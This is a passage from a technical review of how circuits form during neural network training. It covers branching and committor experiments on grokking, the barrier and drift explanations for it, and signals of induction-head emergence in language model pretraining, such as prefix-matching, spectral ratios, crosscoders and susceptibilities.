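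A map gives no early warning in practice, because ΔT is unknown until the branches have generalised. In the parity-matching example, finding out what had changed around epoch 5,000 required training past epoch 9,000, and the full map took 3,310 branches. An ordered map shows that small disturbances no longer scatter the finishing times. It does not identify a circuit, because the scattering could stop before the circuit has begun to grow or when it is nearly complete.

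*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) reintroduced randomness into this kind of experiment by using one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97 from minibatches. From each of 114 checkpoints, Truong tripled weight decay for 200 steps and compared the test loss with that of an otherwise identical control branch. Truong ran this comparison three times per checkpoint, each time with a different batch order.

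After 500 steps, 93% of the variance in the response came from differences between checkpoints and 7% from the redrawn data order. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% by 1,000 steps and 53% by 2,000. The response therefore depends on the checkpoint, but random data order gradually obscures this. Measuring the response after fewer steps limits the effect of data order and avoids waiting for the network to generalise.

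Truong then asked whether ordinary measurements could substitute for this response. Fifteen quantities, including singular values of the weights and the size of the gradient, helped predict the response within a run. On runs left out of the fit, they explained between 10% and 18% of the variation that weight norm and loss did not explain.

Truong next tried to match each checkpoint with one from another run that would respond in the same way. Adding the fifteen quantities reduced the mismatch by 16%. But when Truong shuffled the part of these quantities that weight norm and loss could not predict, the median reduction was still 13%, and 30% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real data. A variable can therefore track progress within one run without putting different runs on a common scale, which it must do to meet the requirement for transfer. The test could have missed a weak signal,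 since it became reliable only at about eight times the measured signal strength.

### Linear mode connectivity

Lin and Wang took their barrier measurement from a method that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced in 2020. Frankle's team trained two copies of one checkpoint on different random data orders, then calculated the loss along the straight line between the final weights. If the loss stays low along the whole line, the copies have linear mode connectivity. In standard image classifiers, copies made at the very start of training ended up separated by a barrier, but copies made somewhat later, still early in training, did not.

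This procedure is close to measuring a committor, but has the advantage of not requiring the end states to be specified. Suppose a checkpoint can lead to either of two solutions, and a branch reaches the first with probability q. Two branches then end in different solutions with probability 2q(1 − q), as the two halves of a path do in guided shooting. This probability is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and about 0.02 when q is 0.99. The share of pairs with a barrier between them would therefore indicate how settled the choice of solution was. It would not indicate which solution was more likely, because q = 0.01 and q = 0.99 give the same value.

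The calculation assumes that a barrier always separates different solutions and never separates equivalent ones, but neither is guaranteed. Two branches could learn the same circuit with their hidden units in a different order, which would put a barrier on the straight line between them. Conversely, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews evidence that curved paths of low loss often join independently trained solutions, even where the straight line crosses a barrier.

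In 2025, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues used a smaller perturbation than earlier work. They removed all randomness from training, nudged the weights at a chosen step and measured how far copies of the network drifted apart. The effect was large for nudges early in training and fell sharply for later ones. The disorder that Lin and Wang saw early in the plateau may be another case of this instability, though it lasted for thousands of epochs after the networks had fitted their data.

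### When rounding decides the outcome

Even an exact restart may not repeat the original run. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. Janati and colleagues ran two control branches from the same reported state with full-batch training. The logged losses and accuracies agreed at the start but differed ten steps later.

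Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how often such differences matter by training a transformer with 11,856 weights to add modulo 10. Ootani trained it twice with each of 300 seeds, once on one processor thread and once on four, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers. A run counted as grokked if its accuracy on unseen questions ever reached 70%.

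Rounding affected which runs generalised but had no detectable effect on how many did. Between one thread and four, the outcome changed for 49 of the 300 seeds, while the number of successes went from 74 to 81. One seed fell from 80% accuracy to zero, and another rose from 25% to 100%. Between CPU and GPU, the outcome changed for 19 of 100 seeds, and the totals were 86 and 85.

We can roughly estimate from these figures how much the seed determines if we treat each change of thread count as a fresh random draw. If every seed had the same 26% chance of success, the two runs would have different outcomes for about 115 of the 300 seeds. The outcomes differed for only 49, so the training examples and batch order that a seed fixes make some runs much more likely to succeed than others. In the comparison of CPU and GPU, equal chances would give about 25 seeds with different outcomes, not far above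 the 19 observed, so the seed determined less.

The task is unusually small, with only 100 possible questions, so accuracy changes in large steps. Depending on the threshold, the number of seeds that changed ranged from 45 to 62 for threads and from 8 to 23 for devices. The delay between fitting the training data and generalising was also unusually short. Ootani does not claim that larger networks are equally fragile.

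When estimating a committor, it is important to control the hardware as carefully as the data. Truong required repeated control branches to match in every bit of the weights and optimiser state before measuring anything. Rounding could also serve as the source of randomness for full-batch training, without any artificial change to the weights. But a single pair of runs on different machines is not enough to show that a condition causes or prevents grokking. Ootani reports that several effects seen in single runs, including an apparent suppression of grokking by the GPU, disappeared when many seeds were compared.

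### Is there a barrier to cross?

Rounding can tip a network only if its fate is finely balanced, which is what we would expect near the top of a barrier. The most direct evidence for a barrier comes from the linear networks that Ersoy and Wiesner placed in a metastable state. Arrhenius's law gives the average escape time τ as

$$\ln \tau = \ln \tau_0 + \frac{\Delta E}{T},$$

where ΔE is the height of the barrier and T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. They measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 seeds each, and a straight line fitted the results with R² = 0.991.

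The height of the barrier is harder to explain. The slope implied a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated for the easiest way out of the trap. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in weight space. But in their formula that correction is proportional to T, so dividing by T turns it into a constant, which can shift the line up or down without changing its slope. The difference might instead come from an error in the constant that converts learning rate into temperature, since the fitted barrier depends directly on it.

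Ordinary training may not meet such a barrier, since networks that started from random weights did not get trapped. Ersoy and Wiesner reproduced a delayed fall in test error by training a network on only 25 examples. It escaped the trap after about 1,500 epochs, but it had also been started there.

The delay in ordinary grokking does not seem to follow Arrhenius's law either. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and found that the delay was roughly proportional to the learning rate to the power −0.50. At that rate, cutting the learning rate tenfold would make the delay about three times as long. Under Arrhenius's law, the same cut would make it about 8,000 times as long, even if the barrier were only as high as the temperature before the cut. The power law leaves over a quarter of the variation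 unexplained (R² = 0.73), but an 8,000-fold increase would be hard to miss.

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) give a different argument for a barrier. They consider networks trained with added noise to equilibrium, and describe each neuron by its overlap with a feature of the task. With little data, the overlaps cluster around zero. At a critical amount of data, new clusters appear at overlaps that match the feature, while some neurons stay near zero. They compare this to droplets forming in a vapour, the standard example of a first-order transition.

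The theory suggests a natural progress variable, the share of neurons that have moved to the new clusters. A committor would probably rise with that share. But the theory describes what happens as the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network changes. It does not give the path of a single training run or how long the run takes. Its assumption of equilibrium is also doubtful for ordinary training, because minibatch noise varies in strength with direction and depends on the weights. Huang and Deng point out that such dynamics need not have an equilibrium of the kind found in physics.

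Bi, Zhang and colleagues (*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, 2026) looked for signs of a true phase transition by training networks on addition with different moduli and different fractions of the data. They measured how strongly each network's representation was concentrated in five directions. As the modulus grew, the change from low to high concentration became sharper and settled near a training fraction of 0.4. Differences between seeds also kept growing, whereas they would have leveled off if the change were smooth.

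A first-order transition should also leave two distinct groups of networks near the critical fraction. Bi and colleagues found only one group, even at the largest moduli, although another statistic suggested a first-order transition. They regard the type of transition as unresolved. Their measurements come from the end of training, so they concern which training sets lead to generalisation and give only indirect evidence about what happens during training.

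### Relaxation and drift without a barrier

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues explain the long delay without a barrier, comparing grokking to a glass, which settles extremely slowly although nothing in particular blocks it. According to the summary of their evidence in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), far more settings of the weights generalise than merely memorise, and the number of accessible settings does not collapse as the network moves from memorising to generalising. This counts against an entropy barrier, a bottleneck where few settings are accessible. The training loss also falls steadily throughout.

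*How to explain grokking* (2024) borrows the term "reaction coordinate" from chemistry to describe movement along the set of weights that fit the training data perfectly. In its account, the network moves at random from narrow ravines in this set to a wide valley where it generalises. The time this takes is proportional to the square of the distance, which the paper uses to relate about 10³ steps for memorisation to 10⁶ for grokking. On a flat landscape, a molecule's committor rises in proportion to the distance covered, so under this account a training committor should rise gradually.

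*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) explains grokking without requiring random motion. As Lin and Wang describe the theory, the network first fits its training data quickly. Weight decay then pulls it slowly along a connected set of solutions that fit the data, towards smaller weights, until it reaches one that generalises.

Slow drift explains the ordered pulse maps well. If weight decay sets the speed of drift, a pulse that raises weight decay by 5% for 500 epochs covers the distance of 525 ordinary epochs, so generalisation comes 25 epochs sooner. A pulse half as strong saves half as many. Drift fits other results less well. In parity matching, the overall weight norm hardly changed during the plateau, which Lin and Wang attribute to a balance between weight decay and the updates that reduce the loss. Under the simplest form of drift, the delay would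 also be inversely proportional to both learning rate and weight decay, but Kataria found weaker dependence, with exponents of −0.50 and −0.64.

Repeated restarts could help to separate these explanations, because they lead to different expectations for branches from a single checkpoint on the plateau:

| Explanation | Finishing times of the branches | Committor for a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
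| Random escape over a barrier | As widely spread as their mean, which stays the same while the network is trapped | Flat during the plateau, then an abrupt rise |
| First-order transition in the neurons | Not given by the equilibrium theory | Probably rises as more neurons specialise |
| Glassy relaxation | Broadly spread, and dependent on how long the network has already trained | Gradual rise without a clear transition state |
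| Slow drift | Close together, with a mean that falls by one epoch per epoch | Near 0 until the remaining time is shorter than the window, then near 1 |

If escape is random, no progress variable can give much warning, because a trapped network does not get closer to escaping over time. If the network is instead drifting slowly toward escape, a variable could in principle forecast the jump thousands of epochs ahead, and the mean remaining time would be a better target than the committor.

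Grokking also happens in full-batch training, so it does not generally require minibatch noise, and the ordered maps are evidence for drift late in the plateau. The choice between drift and noise is still open early in the plateau, where small pulses scatter the finishing times. An experiment to settle this would be large but feasible for small networks. Lin and Wang ran 239,260 branches, enough to restart each of 20 checkpoints 100 times in more than 100 runs.

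## Signals of circuit formation in language model pretraining

Restarting a training run hundreds of times is practical for a network with a few thousand weights, but not for a language model with a billion. Researchers who study pretraining therefore mostly analyse checkpoints from a single run, often ones the model's developer has published. Induction heads are the usual test case because they appear early and researchers can identify them with a simple score.

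### The prefix-matching score

When Catherine Olsson and colleagues connected the small bump in the loss curve with induction heads in 2022, they found the heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Nothing in random text helps to predict the second copy except the first copy. For a sequence of n tokens, a head's prefix-matching score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(i,\, i-n+1),$$

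where α(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j when the model is reading position i. The current token first occurred at position i − n, so i − n + 1 is the position of the token that followed it. A perfect induction head scores close to 1.

The score measures which tokens a head attends to, but not whether it copies them. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) compared the score with three other measures in a 125-million-parameter model: the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, the model's accuracy on the second copy, and the average rank the model gave the correct token there. All four changed abruptly at about the same time, though accuracy changed slightly later.

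The delay between the rise in the prefix-matching score and the rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the score gives early warning. Accuracy improves only when the correct token reaches first place, so it doesn't change when the token rises from 50,257th place to second. The token's average rank does reflect such a rise, and it changed together with the prefix-matching score. Much of the score's apparent lead over behaviour therefore seems to come from using accuracy, which is too crude a measure of behaviour.

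### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the timing from the training settings alone. They trained small models on a billion tokens each, varying the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). They fitted straight segments to each curve of prefix-matching scores and took the first bend as the point of emergence. The number of updates before this point was approximately

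$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 such sequences, it gives about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. With a larger batch, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. This helps explain why published estimates of when they form differ so much. Barez and colleagues give 2.5 to 5 billion tokens for the models in the 2022 work, while Aoyama and colleagues cite other experiments in which the heads appeared after as few as 64 million.

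Model size had no significant effect, and the formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but part of this agreement is automatic because the number of tokens equals the number of updates times B times C, so B and C appear on both sides of the comparison. The consistency across random seeds is more convincing. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six combinations of batch and context size with two more seeds each, and the emergence points varied little, whereas grokking networks generalised at quite different times from one seed to the next.

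The formula forecasts when induction heads will emerge before training starts, so any internal signal computed from checkpoints has to add something to that forecast, such as detecting a run that departs from it. The small variation between seeds also confirms that a method that subtracts the average across runs would need runs with different settings. Batch size is a good setting to vary because it moves the emergence point without consistently changing how steeply the score then rises.

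Data affects whether the heads form at all. In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text and controlled two properties. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the sequence, and *reliability* is how often the same token follows the second time. By their fitted formula, the best head reaches a score of one half when

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

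The required reliability is about 37% if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% if only 1% are. In natural text, the proportion of passages containing repeated pairs changed how steeply the score rose but had no clear effect on when the rise began. A slow rise may therefore reflect the data more than the state of the circuit.

### A spectral signal for individual heads

The prefix-matching score works only for a circuit whose attention pattern researchers already know. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, proposes a more general signal that measures how varied a head's output is. Xu feeds a model 2,000 sequences of the form "filler, A, B, filler, A", where A and B are random tokens, and records each head's output at the second A. The singular values σ of the resulting matrix show how the outputs spread over different directions. The participation ratio is

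$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if every output lies along one direction and 20 if the outputs spread equally over 20 directions. A head that always attends to the same default position tends to have a low ratio. The ratio rises when the head starts to respond to the content of each sequence.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) applied this signal to checkpoints of three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion weights. OLMoE has seven billion but uses about a billion of them for each token. Xu compared the ratio with *induction selectivity*, the head's attention to the correct earlier position relative to a uniform baseline. A head counted as an induction head once its selectivity reached 50, which means it gave about a sixth to a fifth of its attention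 to that position.

These are the figures for the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia model:

| Training tokens | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The ratio had jumped by the checkpoint at 0.54 billion tokens, and selectivity had passed 50 by the one at 6.3 billion, which Xu describes as a lead of about twelvefold. But each change could have happened at any time since the previous checkpoint in the table, so the true lead could be anywhere from twofold to 47-fold.

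A separate calibration by Xu suggests that the lead is towards the lower end. It included a Pythia checkpoint from step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), where at least one head already had an induction selectivity of 125. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues gives about 0.8 billion tokens, which falls within the interval in which this head's selectivity began to rise. This is not an independent test, because the evidence for the formula includes Pythia models.

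The early jump may also have had little to do with induction. At 0.54 billion tokens, the head gave the correct position only a fifth of the baseline attention, and its participation ratio then halved before rising again. The head could at first have been responding to the content of the text in some other way.

For all ten final induction heads across the three models, the ratio was high at or before the checkpoint at which selectivity passed 50. Heads that attend to the previous token showed no lead. Xu warns that the signal indicates specialised computation in general. In models of this size, when heads are ranked by the signal summed over training, generic heads from the first two layers rank above the induction heads. Random attention also produces varied outputs, so some heads in Pythia's first layer start with a ratio of about 60, most of which they lose during training. Xu therefore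 selects a circuit by its attention pattern, then deletes the selected heads to check that they matter.

This combination recovers some circuits well. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, 11 heads had an induction selectivity of at least 50, and deleting them reduced accuracy on the artificial sequences from 3.7% to zero. Only three of the 11 were among the 30 heads with the strongest spectral signal, so a researcher who relied on that signal alone would have missed most of the circuit.

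Xu also trained a model with 51 million weights from six seeds on children's stories that sometimes contained a code word to recall later. In one seed, the ratio of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 at step 400 to about 22 at step 800, while accuracy at recalling the code word rose from 5% to 50%. By step 4,000, deleting these four heads reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while deleting four other heads from the same layer did not change it.

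The signal picked different heads in each seed, as it should if the circuits differ, but in a second seed it missed part of the circuit. Deleting the four heads it picked there lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. The signal did not pick the first-layer heads at the same positions as those in the first seed, but deleting them lowered accuracy to 25%.

### Stable ability, changing heads

In Xu's three large models, two-thirds of the final induction heads had passed the selectivity threshold within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. These percentages depend on the length of training. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and OLMo on about 3 trillion, so a circuit that formed after 6 billion tokens would appear 2% of the way through Pythia's training and about 0.2% of the way through OLMo's.

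The set of heads in the induction circuit changed after the circuit first formed. Xu compared the heads that passed the threshold when the circuit first appeared with those that passed it at the end, and only about a third of the combined set belonged to both groups. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell in selectivity from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, and other heads replaced them. A progress variable based on only those two heads would have wrongly suggested that the model was losing its induction circuit.

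Some heads still contributed to accuracy after losing the induction pattern. Xu deleted heads that had lost the pattern from the final models and compared the effect with deleting random heads in the same layers. Heads that had become attention sinks, which give most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text, no longer contributed. But deleting a head in OLMoE that had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points from the original 4.8%. Finding the earlier copy is one step of induction, so this head had apparently moved to another role in the same circuit. The attention score could not detect this change because it measures the circuit's last step.

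One way to handle the turnover is to reselect the strongest heads at each checkpoint. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) does this for models that gain layers during training, averaging the prefix-matching score over the top 2% of heads. The average fell after early additions of layers and then recovered quickly, but it did not show where the later heads came from. Tracing individual heads showed that ten of the 12 strongest final heads descended from two early ones through copying and further training. Researchers can track an ability with an average over reselected heads, but they also need to trace individual components to track the mechanism behind it.

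### A shared dictionary across checkpoints

Many circuits have no known attention pattern, so some researchers track features instead. They can find these with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features. Training a separate one for each checkpoint therefore makes features hard to match across checkpoints, and some may have no counterpart.

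A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. If x_c is the activity at checkpoint c, the feature activities are

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each checkpoint then has its own matrix for reconstructing its activity from f. A feature keeps its number throughout, while the direction and size of its contribution can change.

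Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this method to study how models learn subject-verb agreement. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B. They chose checkpoints by looking for large changes in accuracy or in the similarity of activations. Pythia's accuracy on the grammar tests rose from near chance at 128 million tokens of training to above 90% at 4 billion.

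They then estimated each feature's effect on the answer. The indirect effect, IE, is the change in the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one when the feature's activity is set to zero. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is

$$\frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

Each feature's importance scores add up to 1 across all checkpoints. In Pythia, a feature that responds to the word piece "-ans" scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, while a feature for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points. Bayazit and colleagues found a general shift from specific word pieces to broader grammatical categories. New features continued to become important after accuracy had levelled off, a change that the accuracy curve could not have shown. In BLOOM, features for single languages often gave way to features shared between languages.

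Three checkpoints date a feature's arrival only roughly. The preposition feature became important at some point between 4 and 286 billion tokens, an interval that covers more than 90% of training. The relative scores can also mislead if read as absolute amounts. A feature with an effect of 0.2 at each of three checkpoints scores 0.33 at each. If its effect at the last checkpoint were 1.6 instead, the first two scores would fall to 0.1, even though its effects at those checkpoints had not changed. The formula also ignores signs, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same score for both.

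A crosscoder of this kind cannot give warning during training either. It computes feature activations from all its checkpoints together, including the last, so it cannot describe an earlier checkpoint without a later one. Bayazit and colleagues also caution that their gradient-based approximations of the effects do not guarantee a causal relationship.

*Learning to Read Out* applies the same idea to weights instead of activity, using the matrix that turns a model's final internal state into scores for tokens. The size of a feature's direction at each checkpoint gives a curve of its growth or decay. Only the curve's shape is meaningful, because the method can multiply all of a feature's sizes by the same factor without changing the fit. A researcher can therefore compare when two features grew but not how large they became.

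### Susceptibilities and gene expression

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares tokens in their contexts using *susceptibilities*, which describe how each attention head affects the prediction of a particular token. Developmental biologists compare cells in a similar way, by measuring how active thousands of genes are in each. In this analogy, tokens correspond to cells and attention heads to genes.

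The calculation moves the weights randomly near a checkpoint, as for the local learning coefficient. In simplified form, the susceptibility of head C for token y in context x is

$$\chi = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\Delta L_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big).$$

ΔL_C is the change in the overall loss L when only that head's weights move, and ℓ_xy is the loss on the token. If changes to the head raise the overall loss and raise the loss on this token even more, χ is negative and the head supports the prediction. If χ is positive, the head suppresses the prediction.

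Wang and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. Each token had a profile of 16 numbers, one per head. They computed 260,000 profiles at each of four checkpoints and mapped them with UMAP, which places similar profiles close together. The map was long and thin because the profiles differed mainly in whether the heads overall supported or suppressed a token.

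As the induction circuit formed, the map thickened. Tokens that completed a repeated pair moved to one side because the induction heads supported them while other heads tended to suppress them. Among these tokens, the second principal component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Random-walk baselines do not apply because the analysis compares tokens at a single checkpoint rather than states over time. The largest component does not capture the circuit, although it held 95% of the variance over all tokens at the end of training. The second component, which reflects the circuit, held only 2.6%.

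The susceptibilities may also give some early warning. Their average for induction tokens began to change slowly at around step 2,000 and changed rapidly shortly before step 10,000, whereas most of the change in the prefix-matching scores came between about steps 8,500 and 17,500. A measure of how strongly the weights connect the heads in the two layers also rose gradually from about step 2,000. Wang and colleagues did not test whether any of these early changes could predict when the circuit would finish forming.

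The map also showed a separate "fin" that they had not been looking for. It consisted of spaces that followed other spaces, arranged roughly by the number of spaces before them, which suggests that the model had learned to count spaces. How it does so is unknown. The fin was not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, and it may be prominent because the tokenizer produces many separate spaces.

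Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more seeds. The same kinds of token occupied similar regions of the map in all four, and each map had a spacing fin. When they analysed each layer separately, the second component picked out the induction circuit in every seed, although the circuit used different heads. Susceptibilities averaged over a type of token therefore transfer between runs better than the scores of individual heads. The fin developed less consistently, first breaking away from the main body of the map in only two of the four seeds.

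### From public checkpoints to controlled changes

A comparison of three published models cannot show that a pattern is general. Developers trained each of Xu's large models only once, and the models differ in their data as well as their design. The ten induction heads come from three runs, so they are not ten independent tests. Four seeds of a small model are better evidence that a pattern recurs, but they are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

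The spacing of checkpoints can also hide the order of events. OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens and already contains an induction circuit, so researchers cannot use that series to look for earlier signals. In the Pythia series that Xu analysed, induction heads, previous-token heads and the first attention sinks all appeared between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. A general signal that rose in this interval could belong to any of them. In OLMo and OLMoE, attention sinks spread to half of all heads only after 264 and 419 billion tokens, more than ten times as many as induction took, so at least those two changes are separate events.

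More closely spaced checkpoints would establish the order of events but not their cause. Clamping, which Singh and colleagues used to separate the subcircuits of an induction circuit, requires control over the training run, as does changing the training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) changed the data for Pythia models of 14 to 160 million weights in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They estimated how much each training sample contributed to a head's induction score, using the gradients of the score and of the sample's loss. They retrained the models through the period in which the heads form, with the original settings and data order. In some runs they ignored the gradients of the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, and in others they repeated those samples.

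Removing the influential samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had almost no effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. The models' ability to learn from earlier text changed in the same direction as the induction heads. This is weaker evidence that the heads cause this ability than Chen and colleagues claim, because repetitive text could also train other components to use earlier context.

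The two kinds of retrained model eventually reached similar induction scores, so the selected samples mainly affected how fast the circuit formed. In one test, the scores still rose noticeably when the team ignored the gradients of a random 95% of samples, which suggests that the circuit does not depend on a few special examples.

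## Controls that separate circuit formation from other changes

A measure can rise during training because a circuit is forming, the network is memorising, its weights are shrinking or the analysis contains a mistake. In the first version of *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, Sivasankar (2026) reported that the hidden units of networks learning modular addition come to agree on one frequency 500 to 3,000 steps before the networks generalise. In a network learning modular multiplication, the agreement seemed to come 10,000 steps after generalisation, and Sivasankar concluded that early agreement was specific to addition. Sivasankar withdrew that conclusion in the revised version because the analysis had averaged activations over inputs with the same sum, even though the network was learning products.

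### The same activations in a different order

For the revised version, Sivasankar trained 20 small transformers to multiply modulo each of three primes (59, 97 and 113) and analysed hidden units in the first layer every 100 steps. The analysis averages each unit's activity over all inputs with the same answer, which gives one number per answer. It then arranges these numbers in some order, applies a Fourier transform and finds the unit's strongest frequency. If the most popular frequency is the strongest one for a share s of the units, and chance would give a share c, the agreement score is

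$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

The score is 0 at chance level and 1 when all units agree.

The order of the answers matters because multiplication turns into addition only if the numbers are in the right order. Every prime has a number g whose powers include all the nonzero remainders, and multiplying two powers of g adds their exponents. A number's exponent is its discrete logarithm. Modulo 11, for example, the powers of 2, starting from 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6. To multiply 5 (2⁴) by 9 (2⁶), we add the exponents to get 2¹⁰, which is 1, the remainder when 45 is divided by 11.

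A network can therefore multiply with the same kind of waves it uses for addition, as long as the waves are functions of the exponent. Suppose a unit's response traces one full cosine cycle as the exponent goes from 0 to 9. All of the response's power is at a single frequency when the inputs are in discrete-logarithm order, but when they are in natural order from 1 to 10, the strongest frequency holds only 38% of the power.

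Sivasankar compared the discrete-logarithm order with the natural order and with random orders, using the same networks and score. The discrete-logarithm order was the first to reach a score of 0.50 in all 60 networks, or in 59 if the score had to stay there for 500 steps. General changes such as shrinking weights affect every order alike, so the difference suggests structure specific to multiplication.

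However, the fixed threshold of 0.50 exaggerates the result. In a wrong order, even a layer organised perfectly around one frequency scores only about 0.35 to 0.40, so it can hardly reach the threshold. Untrained networks also start higher in the right order. For modulus 97, the 95th percentile of their scores was 0.24 in discrete-logarithm order and 0.05 in natural order.

Sivasankar therefore repeated the comparison with equal-rise thresholds, each set the same distance above the untrained level for that order. For distances from 0.10 to 0.35, the discrete-logarithm reading still crossed its threshold first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime. The smallest distance is the fairest test because it sets the natural-order threshold low enough to reach easily (0.15 for modulus 97).

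The same check changed the result for one of six other groups, D16, which consists of the 32 rotations and reflections of a regular 16-sided polygon. Each group has its own irreducible representations, which play the role of waves. On D16, the reading based on these representations beat random orders by 18 networks to 1 with the fixed threshold, but with equal rises the difference was not significant at any distance. This may be partly because the score ignores the simplest, one-dimensional representations, which held about half of the power in the trained D16 networks, compared with 15% in untrained ones.

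A wrong order also has to differ enough from the right one to serve as a control. The datasets for D16 and four of the other groups happened to list their elements in nearly the right order, and on some of these groups an ideal layer could score a perfect 1.00 in the dataset order. On all five groups, the structure appeared at about the same time in the dataset order as in the irreducible representations.

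### Why moving first is weak evidence

In all 179 runs that grokked, the model memorised the training set first, and on average memorisation preceded grokking by more than the agreement score did. Training accuracy would therefore pass a test of lead time more easily than the score, although it gives no information about the circuit. Sivasankar therefore withdrew the claim that the score was the earliest available predictor.

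The score also poorly predicted when a particular network would grok. Within a task, the rank correlation between synchronisation time and grokking time was only 0.18. In eight of nine tasks, the delay between synchronisation and grokking varied more from seed to seed than the grokking step did. For multiplication modulo 97, the standard deviation was 1,110 steps for the delay and 549 for the grokking step. Guessing the average grokking step would have been more accurate than adding the average delay to the synchronisation time.

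Sivasankar also withdrew a causal claim. In the first version, copies of one network continued from step 1,000, when the score was already 0.84, with weight decay of 1, 2 or 3. They generalised after another 3,000, 1,500 and 1,000 steps respectively. This seemed to show that the circuit was complete and that the network only had to lose its memorised answers. But the experiment changed weight decay, not synchronisation, and stronger weight decay could also have helped the rest of the circuit form sooner.

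The agreement may not be part of the main computation. In one network that had learned modular addition, removing the measured layer lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other major component lowered it by at least 88.

A signal that precedes an ability is more informative if researchers also report how often it appears in runs where the ability never arrives. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, built such runs for induction heads. The signal was a first-layer head's attention to the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The signal crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before copying arrived, and the two times had a rank correlation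 of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss gave the same correlation but only 50 steps of warning, so judging a signal requires both the correlation and the lead time.

The signal gave no false alarms in ten runs without repeated passages or in five runs with a single layer, where an ordinary induction circuit cannot form. Howe then made the next token in the language depend on the previous token as well as the current one. Attending to the previous token now helped with ordinary prediction, and the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not develop.

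A combined alarm, which also required an early improvement in copying, gave no false alarms in the ten runs where induction did not develop. In runs where induction did develop, it still came a median of 1,900 steps before the full ability. However, zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. Because the combined alarm requires copying to improve first, it also no longer comes before every change in behaviour.

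Howe's signal can forecast when an ability will arrive, as the original definition of a progress measure requires, whereas the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues cannot. With the rule fixed in advance, copying arrived within the predicted 300-step interval in ten of ten runs of a wider model and nine of ten runs on a new language. This rule assumes a fixed delay between the alarm and the arrival of copying, so it fails if the pace of training changes. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule, which predicts arrival at about 1.19 times the alarm step, gave correct intervals in all five runs at a new learning rate. The forecasts cover one ability in small models and require knowing in advance which head forms first.

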